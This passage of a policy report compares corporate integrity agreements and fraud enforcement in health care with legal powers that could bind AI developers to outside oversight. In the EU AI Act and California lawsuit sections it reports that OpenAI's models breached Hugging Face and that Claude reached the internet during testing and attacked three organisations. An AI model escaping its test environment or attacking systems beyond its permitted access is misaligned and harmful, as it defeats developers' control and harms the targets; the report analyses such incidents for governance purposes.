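Lawsuits look more effective in research that covers several drugs at once. Elissa Philip Gentry, a lawyer and economist, estimated the average effect of several False Claims Act settlements on prescriptions. According to the abstract, which appears in Public Citizen's *Do False Claims Act suits deter off-label drug promotion?*, doctors significantly reduced unapproved uses after a settlement. Gentry's explanation is that a suit often reveals whether an unapproved use is appropriate. If so, settlements work partly by informing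 doctors, and could reduce prescribing even if the company did not change its conduct.

Forlines (2018), in *Essays on the Role of Government Regulation and Policy*, studied the threat of a lawsuit rather than its outcome. After whistleblower laws took effect, spending and prescriptions fell by up to 14% for drugs that doctors often prescribe for unapproved uses. Companies may have toned down their marketing, or doctors may have become more cautious. Together with the Neurontin study, this suggests that an industry may respond to the general risk of lawsuits even when a company with a very profitable drug does not respond to its own case. None of the three studies isolates the effect of the duties in an agreement.

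### Lawsuits over hospital admissions

A recent study of hospitals has a stronger design because the lawsuits it examined reached different hospitals at different times. Howard and Leder-Luis (2026), in *Reducing Waste through Anti-Fraud Enforcement*, used all Medicare claims from 2005 to 2019 to study suits that accused hospitals of admitting emergency patients who did not need to stay. The suits reduced admission rates by 3.6 percentage points without raising death rates, and saved Medicare an estimated $1.3 billion over five years.

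Staggered timing helps to rule out national trends, which a comparison around a single date cannot do. Deaths did not rise, which suggests that the hospitals mostly cut unnecessary admissions. But the estimate is for the lawsuit as a whole. When a case ended with a fine and an agreement on the same day, as the one against Community Health Systems did, a lasting fall in admissions could be due to either. The result shows that a large organisation can change an entrenched and profitable practice under legal pressure, but not that five years of oversight added to the effect.

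### Social-responsibility scores

*Are U.S. Government Enforcement Actions Effective at Improving Business Ethics?* (Bunks, 2021), a dissertation, compared companies' social-responsibility scores before and after 37 enforcement actions. Some of the companies were in health care and had signed corporate integrity agreements. The scores cover areas such as a company's products, treatment of employees and role in the community. They rose significantly in the three years after settlement, particularly in diversity and community.

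These are weak measures of whether a company obeys fraud law. A drug maker could improve both by appointing more women to its board and giving more to local charities, while still paying doctors to prescribe its drugs. A company that has just paid a large fine also has a strong motive to repair its reputation. Bunks found little evidence that companies with poor scores were more likely to face enforcement in the first place, so a higher score is not good evidence that a company has reformed.

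A second part of the dissertation covers 88 foreign-bribery cases across all industries. In these cases, scores began to rise when the misconduct came to light, on average four years before the settlement, and they rose more at companies that faced larger penalties. Duties that begin at settlement cannot have started this rise. Whatever the scores measure, the investigation and the prospect of a fine seem to have started it.

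### Nursing homes under integrity agreements

One evaluation, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Nursing Home Corporations Under Quality of Care Corporate Integrity Agreements* (2009), does examine the duties directly. It covers 15 companies with a total of 1,104 nursing homes. Their agreements began between June 2000 and December 2005. The companies had been investigated for poor care, and each had a quality-of-care monitor, as the children's dental chain did.

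The evaluators first checked whether the companies had done what they promised. All 15 had written policies, trained their staff, set up complaint lines and appointed compliance officers. Nine already had compliance departments, but these had mostly dealt with matters such as billing and left quality of care to clinical managers. The agreements made quality of care part of the compliance department's job.

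The evaluators then went through 168 reports by the monitors and found 611 recommendations, suggestions or concerns. Later reports allowed them to follow up 485 of these:

- the companies had acted on 75%;
- another 18% never came up again, which the monitors took as a sign that the companies had dealt with them;
- the monitors had to repeat 6%.

The companies' rate of response is good, but the evaluators could not trace 126 of the items. If the companies ignored all 126, they acted on only about 60% of the total.

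Three companies at first resisted their monitors. The owners of one home tried to have their monitor replaced, and the inspector general refused. Two other companies delayed signing contracts with their monitors or would not pay them, and gave in only after the inspector general demanded stipulated penalties, even though such penalties are small.

The changes did not reach every home. Federal rules require each nursing home to have a committee that meets every quarter to find and fix problems with care. The evaluators asked for 18 months of minutes from a random sample of 407 homes. Six companies could supply minutes for fewer than half of the quarters, and seven had homes with no record of following up their own plans. Some committees may have met without keeping minutes. Still, the companies were much better at producing policies at headquarters than evidence of action in the homes. The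 same gap could easily arise at a drug maker with thousands of sales representatives.

The evaluation could not establish whether residents received better care. Managers at every company named some benefit, and four companies credited the agreement with improving care, but they were talking to the office that could penalise them. The evaluators had inspection results and 28 standard measures, such as the rate of pressure sores, but decided they could not use these to judge performance because nobody had set a benchmark for good care.

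Researchers could still run a fair test without a benchmark, because regulators collect data on measures such as pressure sores from nursing homes across the country. They could compare the change in pressure sores at homes under agreements with the change at similar homes without one. This would show whether the most intensive form of the agreement improves anything besides paperwork, though it would provide little evidence about drug makers, which seldom have this kind of monitor.

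There is better evidence that outside checking can change behaviour when the checker can see the conduct. Shi (2021) studied Medicare's audits of hospital claims and found that most of the savings came from admissions that hospitals avoided in later years, not from money the auditors recovered. Hospitals spent about $216 on compliance for every $1,000 saved. The audits resemble the claims reviews in many integrity agreements, but reviewers at drug makers have no comparable set of records in which each entry is either justified or not.

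The effect of oversight may also fade after it ends. In 2010 GAO reported that most of the poorly performing nursing homes that completed a federal programme of special scrutiny had improved significantly, but some did not sustain the improvement. Some of the improvement may have happened without the programme, because homes selected after an unusually bad year tend to look better the next year anyway. The relapses are harder to explain this way, and they resemble what happened at the drug makers that dropped reforms after their agreements ended.

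### Approval in advance and punishment afterwards

All these methods act after a company has received the money. Medicare tried acting before payment with ambulance rides. Patients whose kidneys have failed usually need dialysis three times a week, and Medicare pays for an ambulance only if the patient has no other safe way to travel. From 2003 to 2017, it spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million ambulance rides for dialysis patients, many for people who could have gone by car.

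The Justice Department brought 43 criminal and 26 civil cases over such rides. Then, in December 2014, Medicare began to require advance approval for them in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina. An ambulance company had to show that a patient needed regular rides before Medicare would pay for them. The rule spread to five more states and Washington, DC, in 2016, and to the whole country by August 2022.

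*Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) used this staggered timing to compare the rule with the lawsuits. For each, it compared the change over two years in the affected court districts with the change elsewhere.

| Measure | Change in Medicare payments | Change in rides |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | −68% | −60% |
| First criminal case in the district | −19% | −24% |
| First civil case in the district | No significant change | No significant change |

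The 60% figure is the paper's regression estimate converted into a percentage. A 2021 draft by Eliason and colleagues put the fall in rides at nearly 53%. On any of these figures, the rule reduced rides far more than the lawsuits did. The researchers found no sign that patients missed treatment or became sicker, and they estimate that Medicare would have saved $4.8 billion if it had introduced the rule in 2003. Microeconomic Insights' *Ambulance Taxis* puts the rule's cost at under $30 million a year.

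The finding on civil cases is uncertain because its margin of error allows for a fall in payments of up to about 23%. The researchers also counted two years from the date of filing, but a whistleblower suit can stay sealed for longer than that, as the Neurontin suit did. If some of the ambulance suits were still sealed during those two years, rival companies could not have reacted to them.

Eliason and colleagues give two reasons why lawsuits did so little: the companies had few assets to lose, and they were unlikely to be caught. In simplified form, a company that cares only about money faces this expected penalty:

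expected penalty = chance of being caught × the smaller of the penalty and the company's assets

Suppose a company collects $1 million for unnecessary rides. Triple damages would be $3 million, but the company has a 5% chance of being caught and only $200,000 that the government could seize, so its expected penalty is $10,000. Even if it could pay in full, the expected penalty would be only $150,000. Criminal cases add the threat of prison, which does not depend on a company's assets. This may be why they had some effect. Requiring approval in advance prevents the company from collecting most of the $1 million.

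Demand for rides also continued after one company was sued. In the 2021 draft, 57% of patients whose ambulance company closed after being charged were taking ambulance rides again the next month.

Of the two reasons, only the low chance of detection applies to drug makers, since most of their cases depend on an insider coming forward. A lack of assets does not protect large drug companies, because they can afford very large fines. The hospitals that Howard and Leder-Luis studied could pay as well, which may be why lawsuits worked better there.

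Kesselheim and colleagues cite a study of Neurontin prescriptions for bipolar disorder in Florida. Prescribing did not fall when the promotion stopped, but it did fall once the insurer required approval in advance. That rule limits the damage from illegal marketing without stopping the marketing, because it applies to prescriptions, not promotion.

Medicare's approach to ambulance rides would be harder to apply to a drug maker's own conduct. An official can decide from a medical file whether a patient is able to sit in a car. Deciding whether a company needs another consultant takes more judgment, and no government programme pays the consultant's fee, so none can withhold it. Veloxis must justify each consultant in writing, but its own staff give the approval. In the ambulance programme, Medicare made the decision and had no interest in selling more rides.

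## Legal powers that could bind an AI developer to an agreement

Medicare could require advance approval for ambulance rides because it paid for them. No public programme pays for AI models on that scale, so officials need another way to get a developer to sign something like a corporate integrity agreement. How useful a legal power would be depends on who holds it, what triggers it, what the developer loses by refusing to sign, and whether the terms can require an outside reviewer.

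| Power | Who holds it | Trigger | Cost of refusing | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Suspected breach, or a serious risk to the EU | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; limits on sales | Yes, experts the Commission appoints |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | Failure to publish, follow or report what the law requires | Up to $1 million per violation | Not required |
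| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | State attorney general | Much the same | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Not required |
| Charity law | State attorneys general | A charity restructures | The state may try to block the deal | Possible, but narrow in OpenAI's case |
| Consumer protection law | Federal Trade Commission | Deceptive or unfair conduct | A lawsuit, with large fines mainly for breaking an earlier order | Yes |
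| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Commerce Department and attorneys general | The developer's size | Up to $1 million a day | Yes, licensed by the government |
| Federal contracting | Federal agencies | Misconduct, or an agency's own choice | Federal sales | Yes, in some agreements |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, protect them from theft, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning dangers large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026.

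The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. The Commission can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This resembles exclusion from Medicare, except that it can apply to one product rather than the whole business.

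The first test of these powers has begun. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October and was still assessing their replies in early December.

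The outcome may depend on an exemption for research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute that the Act applies, because both incidents happened while the companies were testing. If the lawyers are right, the Commission has little leverage over what happens in a laboratory before release, and a developer has little reason to make it promises about testing.

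#### Commitments that the Commission can make binding

Article 93 of the Act is the closest thing in current law to the bargain behind an integrity agreement. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The Commission asks the developer for documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
2. If it finds a serious problem, it can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before telling it what to do.
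3. During the dialogue, the developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk.
4. The Commission can make those commitments binding by a formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

Like a drug maker, the developer takes on duties and avoids a worse outcome, and the Commission does not have to prove that the developer broke the law. Nothing in the article stops a developer from offering to pay for an outside reviewer, as long as the review helps reduce a systemic risk.

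The article leaves a gap, because the Act does not list breaking a commitment that the developer offered among the conduct for which the Commission can fine it. The list does include ignoring a measure that the Commission requested. The Commission could argue that a broken commitment breaches the Act in general, but a developer's lawyers would contest this.

EU competition law, which has a similar procedure, does list broken commitments as grounds for a fine. In 2009 Microsoft committed to show Windows users a browser choice screen for five years. A software update later dropped the screen for about 15 million users. The Commission had relied on Microsoft's own compliance reports and did not notice for more than a year. In 2013 it fined the company €561 million. The case shows that breaking a binding commitment can bring a heavy fine, but that the Commission needs someone other than the company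 to check compliance.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Its fullest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must:

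- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger;
- protect employees who report serious dangers.

The duty to follow the framework matters most here. SB 53 turned what had been a developer's promise to the public into a legal obligation in California. If a developer ignores its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Employees who suffer retaliation for coming forward can also sue, according to the law firm Steptoe. Unlike the False Claims Act, SB 53 does not give them a share of any penalty.

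SB 53 largely lets the developer decide what its framework contains and change it later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. A company can therefore often legally drop a promise it finds inconvenient. The law also does not require outside checks on compliance. Silberman and Craig (2025), of the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, point out that broader proposals in 2024 had included mandatory outside audits. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) adds that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause.

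New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. When it takes effect on January 1, 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

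Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act provides for a negotiated agreement. An attorney general could still settle a case on terms that go beyond the statute, as the inspector general does with drug makers. The state would have to find a violation first, and a $1 million penalty is a small threat to a company that spends billions on computing each year. A developer would more likely sign because of the publicity, or because it faced other claims at the same time.

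#### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California has already brought a case of that broader kind. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026 (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). He accuses the company of being a public nuisance and of making deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

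California alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the attack on Hugging Face was therefore foreseeable. Johnson (2026) quotes the complaint at length in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* but mentions no claim under SB 53. No court has ruled on the allegations.

This lawsuit makes OpenAI's position more like that of a drug maker under investigation, because the state is looking at past conduct and OpenAI could offer to change its practices as part of a settlement. Many states also sued opioid makers for public nuisance, and some of those cases ended with detailed limits on how the companies could do business.

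The state's threat is harder to measure than the threat of exclusion, though. California would have to win in court, and it is unclear how a judge would apply nuisance law to an escape from a test environment. A company that expects to win may prefer a trial to five years of supervision.

### The terms OpenAI accepted in 2025

OpenAI was already bound by an agreement with California when the state sued. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a commercial arm. In December 2024 it proposed to free that arm from the nonprofit's control. Charity law protects a nonprofit's assets and mission, so the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, could go to court to stop the plan.

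OpenAI changed course in 2025 and proposed to turn the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired outside lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis to examine the plan. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit. In OpenAI's case, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

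Both states agreed not to object in October 2025, in return for conditions. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI includes the following:

- On safety and security, the for-profit company's directors may consider only the mission, and not what shareholders would gain.
- A Safety and Security Committee remains under the nonprofit's board. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
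- The committee's chair may not sit on the for-profit board but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.
- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year.
- The nonprofit must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the mission, a cut in its own power to appoint directors, or a move out of California.

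The power to halt a release goes further than anything in a typical integrity agreement. Veloxis's compliance officer can report a bad consulting contract to the board, but the company's agreement does not let a separate committee stop it from selling its drug. The memorandum also has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's consent.

#### Weak outside checks

The memorandum is much weaker on verification. It does not require an independent reviewer of OpenAI's safety work or signed statements that the company is complying, and it sets no fixed penalties. The attorney general can hire experts at OpenAI's expense, but only to review the few transactions that require 21 days' notice. If OpenAI breaks a promise, the state must take the dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court. The inspector general abandoned a form of agreement much like this one because it was costly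 to enforce.

OpenAI had promised the state "timely information" about its operations in connection with their regular meetings. Eleven months after they signed the agreement, the state's 2026 investigation led it to subpoena OpenAI for information about the summer's incidents (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted communications. If so, the meetings did not give the state the information it needed. A duty like the one Veloxis accepted, to report each event and its root cause within 30 days, would have left OpenAI less room to decide what to share.

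Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, calls the outcome a substantial improvement in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) but identifies several problems. Only a September 2024 document, which OpenAI has not published, appears to set out the safety committee's full powers. The two boards consist of almost the same people, so directors must protect the mission in one meeting and run the business in another. Shareholders with two-thirds of the votes can remove up to a third of the for-profit's directors in any 12-month period.

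Some critics doubt that the nonprofit will use its powers. One told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit also has a financial reason to hesitate, because it owned about 26% of the company after the restructuring and will receive more shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A committee that halts a release could therefore reduce the money available for the nonprofit's charitable work.

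The attorneys general could intervene if the nonprofit's directors neglected their duties, for example by allowing a dangerous release for commercial reasons. To do so, the attorneys general would need to learn of the danger in time and persuade a judge that the directors had acted wrongly. An outside reviewer with access to the test results could help with both.

States cannot easily repeat this bargain with other developers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are not controlled by charities, so they don't need this kind of permission. Even with OpenAI, the states had the most leverage before the restructuring closed, because they could delay a change the company wanted.

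### The Facebook order of 2019

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against any company that deceives its customers, and this power covers almost every AI developer. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can sue for large penalties if the company breaks an order it has already accepted.

Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over claims that it had misled users about who could see their information. The order was to last 20 years and required an outside assessment of the company's privacy programme every two years. In 2018, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of users through a quiz app. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had judged Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned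 of the misuse in 2015.

The FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order. In July 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue the year before, and to accept a stricter order for another 20 years. A federal court approved the deal in April 2020. Several parts will be familiar from integrity agreements:

- **Board committee.** Independent directors oversee privacy. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the shareholder votes, cannot simply dismiss them.
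- **Certifications.** Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers must certify every quarter that the privacy programme meets the order's terms, and every year that the company is obeying the whole order. A false certification can bring personal civil or criminal penalties.
- **Assessor.** The FTC approves the outside assessor and can remove it. The assessor must do its own sampling and testing, and may not rely mainly on what managers say.
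- **Incident reports.** Facebook must tell the FTC within 30 days when someone gains improper access to the data of 500 or more users.

The rule on testing addresses the failure of the first order, because an assessor who accepts management's description of its controls learns only what management believes or wants known. Facebook still pays the assessor, but it needs the FTC's approval of the assessor and not just the absence of an objection. This gives the FTC more say over the assessor than the inspector general has over a review organization.

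Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement, objecting that it left Facebook's business of collecting data and selling advertising largely intact and did not hold executives personally responsible for past violations. The order mostly set rules on procedure rather than conduct, so the company had to document its decisions about data but could keep making most of them.

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook, by then called Meta, had broken the new order as well. It cited gaps that the assessor had found and proposed to bar the company from profiting from the data of users under 18. Meta denied the allegations and challenged the FTC's authority to change the order. The new order may not have made the company comply, but its assessor did find problems, whereas the old one had largely reassured the agency.

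The FTC could use the same power against an AI developer that told customers it followed its safety framework but did not. It would not need a new law, and the Facebook order shows that it can demand an outside assessor, executive certifications and a board committee in a single order. But the process is slow. The $5 billion penalty came seven years after the first order, and only because Facebook was accused of violating that order. A developer not already under an order would face a much smaller threat of penalties.

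Deception is also an awkward basis for safety rules, because a company that discloses that it takes large risks has deceived nobody, and a company that promises little is harder to catch in a deception than one that promises a lot. SB 53 partly solves this by requiring developers to publish a framework.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require outside review even when a developer has not misled anyone. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

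The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The duties depend on a company's size. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a safety framework, comply with it and hire an outside auditor every year to check. A "very large" developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department.

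The auditor would report whether the developer had followed its own framework, while the verification organization would judge whether the framework and the developer's safeguards were good enough. The difference matters because a developer with a weak framework could pass the auditor's review every year.

The verification process would run on short deadlines:

1. At least every six months, the organization sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.
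2. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations.
3. The organization has seven days to say whether that is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department a summary that includes the organization's opinion, and publishes the report with redactions.

Sending the report to both at once would prevent the developer from softening the findings first. If the organization concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

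The developer would still choose and pay the organization, as drug makers choose and pay their reviewers. But the organization could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Leniency would therefore put its whole business in this field at risk. The bill weakens this incentive to be strict by protecting licensed organizations from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed.

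The bill defines a model as acceptably safe if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Under that test, a very profitable or medically useful model could pass with a larger risk than a less useful one. Two honest reviewers could also reach opposite conclusions, since nobody can measure the benefits or the risks with much confidence.

Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred, whereas an integrity agreement typically allows 30 days. Breaches could cost up to $1 million a day, and courts could order a developer to comply. Prosecutors could use that power to negotiate something like an integrity agreement with a developer that had broken the law, adding duties suited to the offence.

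#### Emergency orders and state laws

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one that a developer used only internally. A first order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it by making new findings. The developer could demand a hearing within the department and challenge a final order in court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

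These orders would be easier to use than exclusion because they can be narrow. The secretary could limit one use of one model, or restrict who had access to it, without affecting the company's other customers.

In exchange for federal rules, the bill would block states from imposing new duties on developers about risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the July bill sets no end date. The bill would probably override much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, although states could still enforce laws that do not single out AI developers.

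The bill could also limit what states can obtain in a settlement, because it blocks any state "order, or other requirement" that imposes new duties in those areas. If a state demanded an outside audit to settle a nuisance suit, the developer might argue that the bill blocks the audit. The state would reply that the suit rested on general law. If Congress wants states to keep negotiating agreements like OpenAI's, it should say so in the bill.

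### Federal control over releases

The federal government has already influenced which models developers release, without new legislation. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how this happened in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. On June 2, President Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

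Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to both. On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received approval for a broad launch in early July. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it.

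The center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes the administration, but OpenAI itself said it had restricted the launch because officials asked. The center also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been justified and that another administration might have done the same.

The episode shows that control over a release is very strong leverage over a developer, which loses sales every day that it waits and may see rivals catch up. The government could in principle approve a launch in return for outside reviews, incident reports and certifications. But the developer would be bargaining under rules it could not read, with no clear way to appeal, and the public would not know what the developer had promised.

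### Whether losing federal contracts resembles exclusion

In 2026 the Defense Department also tried to use its position as a customer to get Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. From February, the administration fought in federal court to label the company a "supply chain risk", which can keep its products out of defence work. During the dispute, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems.

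Losing federal business is like exclusion in that the government refuses to pay, but the amounts differ greatly. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a large part of the medicines Americans use, while Anthropic's 2025 contract with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million. Even for a developer that barely met the FRONTIER Act's top revenue threshold of $5 billion over three years, a contract of that size would be 4% of revenue.

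The supply chain label can do more damage than the lost contract, because companies that sell to the military may also stop using the product. Even so, Anthropic did not yield when the department threatened its federal business. A developer with many private customers can afford to refuse the government's demands.

Under federal purchasing rules, the government can debar a company from federal contracts, usually for up to three years, if fraud or other serious misconduct shows that the company is not a responsible supplier. The company receives notice and a chance to respond. Agencies can also sign an administrative agreement with a company instead of debarring it, which works much like a corporate integrity agreement.

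For example, the Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP from new federal contracts in November 2012, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. In March 2014 the agency lifted the suspension in return for a five-year agreement on safety, ethics and corporate governance. BP had to pay for an independent auditor, approved by the agency, to check its compliance every year.

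An agency could offer similar terms to an AI developer after a serious safety failure. It would need evidence of misconduct, and the threat of debarment would work best against a developer that wanted to sell much more to the government. The government would also have to consider whether it could do without the developer's model. If only two or three companies can supply what the military wants, debarring one could deprive the government of a model it needs, just as excluding the only maker of a drug could deprive patients of that drug.

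#### Use for purposes other than safety

The Pentagon dispute also shows how this kind of power can work against safety. Anthropic lost business because it wanted to keep limits on how the government used its models. If officials can punish a developer for keeping such limits, other developers may decide not to set any.

The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could also delay one company's model while approving a competitor's, give early access to political allies, or demand changes to a model's answers about politics as an unwritten condition of release. These examples are hypothetical, but the administration has issued an order against what it calls "woke AI", and it was fighting Anthropic in court when it restricted the company's models.

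The inspector general also has broad discretion, but its statutory grounds, published criteria and hearings leave a record that a court or journalist can examine.

The FRONTIER Act includes some of the same safeguards. The commerce secretary would have to state the factual basis for a final order, publish it with any necessary redactions and defend it in court. The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk.

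That last rule covers only actions based at least substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. An official who restricted a model on other grounds, such as a contract dispute or a weak supply chain, could claim that the rule did not apply. Congress could narrow this gap by also requiring published reasons and quick court review when an agency bars a developer on those grounds.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

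A law must also specify what it regulates. Many AI rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) that the law should instead single out the companies that spend the most on developing AI and regulate how they operate.

The computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to its danger because training methods improve. Suppose a model takes 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and developers learn each year to get the same result with a third of the computing power. Two years later, an equally capable model needs only about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, so it falls below a threshold of 10^26 although it is just as dangerous. A company's spending is less likely to fall, because developers tend to use the savings to build stronger models.

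Many risks also arise from how a company works rather than from a finished product. A developer needs secure computers, honest reporting to its board, and staff who can raise concerns, whichever model it is training. The 2026 breaches happened during testing, and rules that begin when a company puts a model on sale could miss such incidents, as the dispute over the EU's research exemption shows. Rules that apply to the company itself could also cover test environments and internal use.

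Integrity agreements normally bind the whole company. An agreement tied to one AI model would soon be out of date, since developers release new ones every few months, but an agreement with the developer could last five years and cover each new model.

A company's spending is an imperfect measure of the danger its models pose. A small team might build a hazardous model cheaply, perhaps by modifying one that a larger developer had released, and a rich company might spend billions on harmless products. Spending thresholds also give companies a reason to divide their work among subsidiaries. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by counting affiliates together, but it does not adequately address small teams that build hazardous models.

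The bill combines the two approaches, and its computing threshold shows why this is difficult. The bill's heaviest duties depend on revenue and spending, but they apply only to a company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. The government could raise the threshold but not lower it. If training became much more efficient, a company could spend $10 billion and build some of the world's most capable models, yet not be covered by the law because none of them used enough computing power.

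A better rule would cover any company that spends heavily or has built a model that independent testing has shown to be dangerous. The spending test would cover the few companies at the frontier before anything went wrong. The danger test would cover a small developer with an unusually capable model, but only if somebody tested it. Emergency powers can still apply to particular models, as they do in the bill, because in a crisis the government may need to stop one system without supervising the whole company that built it.

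## What an outside reviewer can check at an AI developer

The Facebook order, the EU AI Act and the FRONTIER Act all provide for outside experts with access to a company. How much such a reviewer could establish at an AI developer depends on the kind of question. In a step check, the reviewer asks whether the developer did something it promised, such as running a test or filing a report. In a control test, the reviewer asks whether a safeguard works. In a risk judgment, the reviewer asks whether the remaining danger is as small as the developer says.

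| | At a drug maker | At an AI developer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step check | Does each consultant's file contain a statement of need? | Did the developer test the model for help with biological weapons before release? | Dated records |
| Control test | Do the approval rules stop payments for work that nobody did? | Does the filter block requests for such help? | Trials of the safeguard |
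| Risk judgment | How likely is it that staff are still bribing doctors? | How likely is it that the model will cause a catastrophe? | Everything above, plus judgment |

Reviewers in the drug industry mostly do step checks and control tests. They look for written rules, check whether staff followed them in a sample of transactions, and report the gaps. Nobody asks them to certify that little bribery remains. The board compliance expert goes further and judges whether the whole programme works, but does not estimate how much lawbreaking is left.

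### An AI example of each check

An outside reviewer can easily check whether an AI developer took a promised step, as reviewers do with drug companies. If a developer has promised to test every new model before release, the reviewer can compare the test date with the release date. The reviewer must also confirm that the tested model is the released one, because developers often keep training a model after the first tests. To do this, the reviewer can compare cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the model's files, from the time of the test and the time of release. The hashes would differ if anyone had changed the files.

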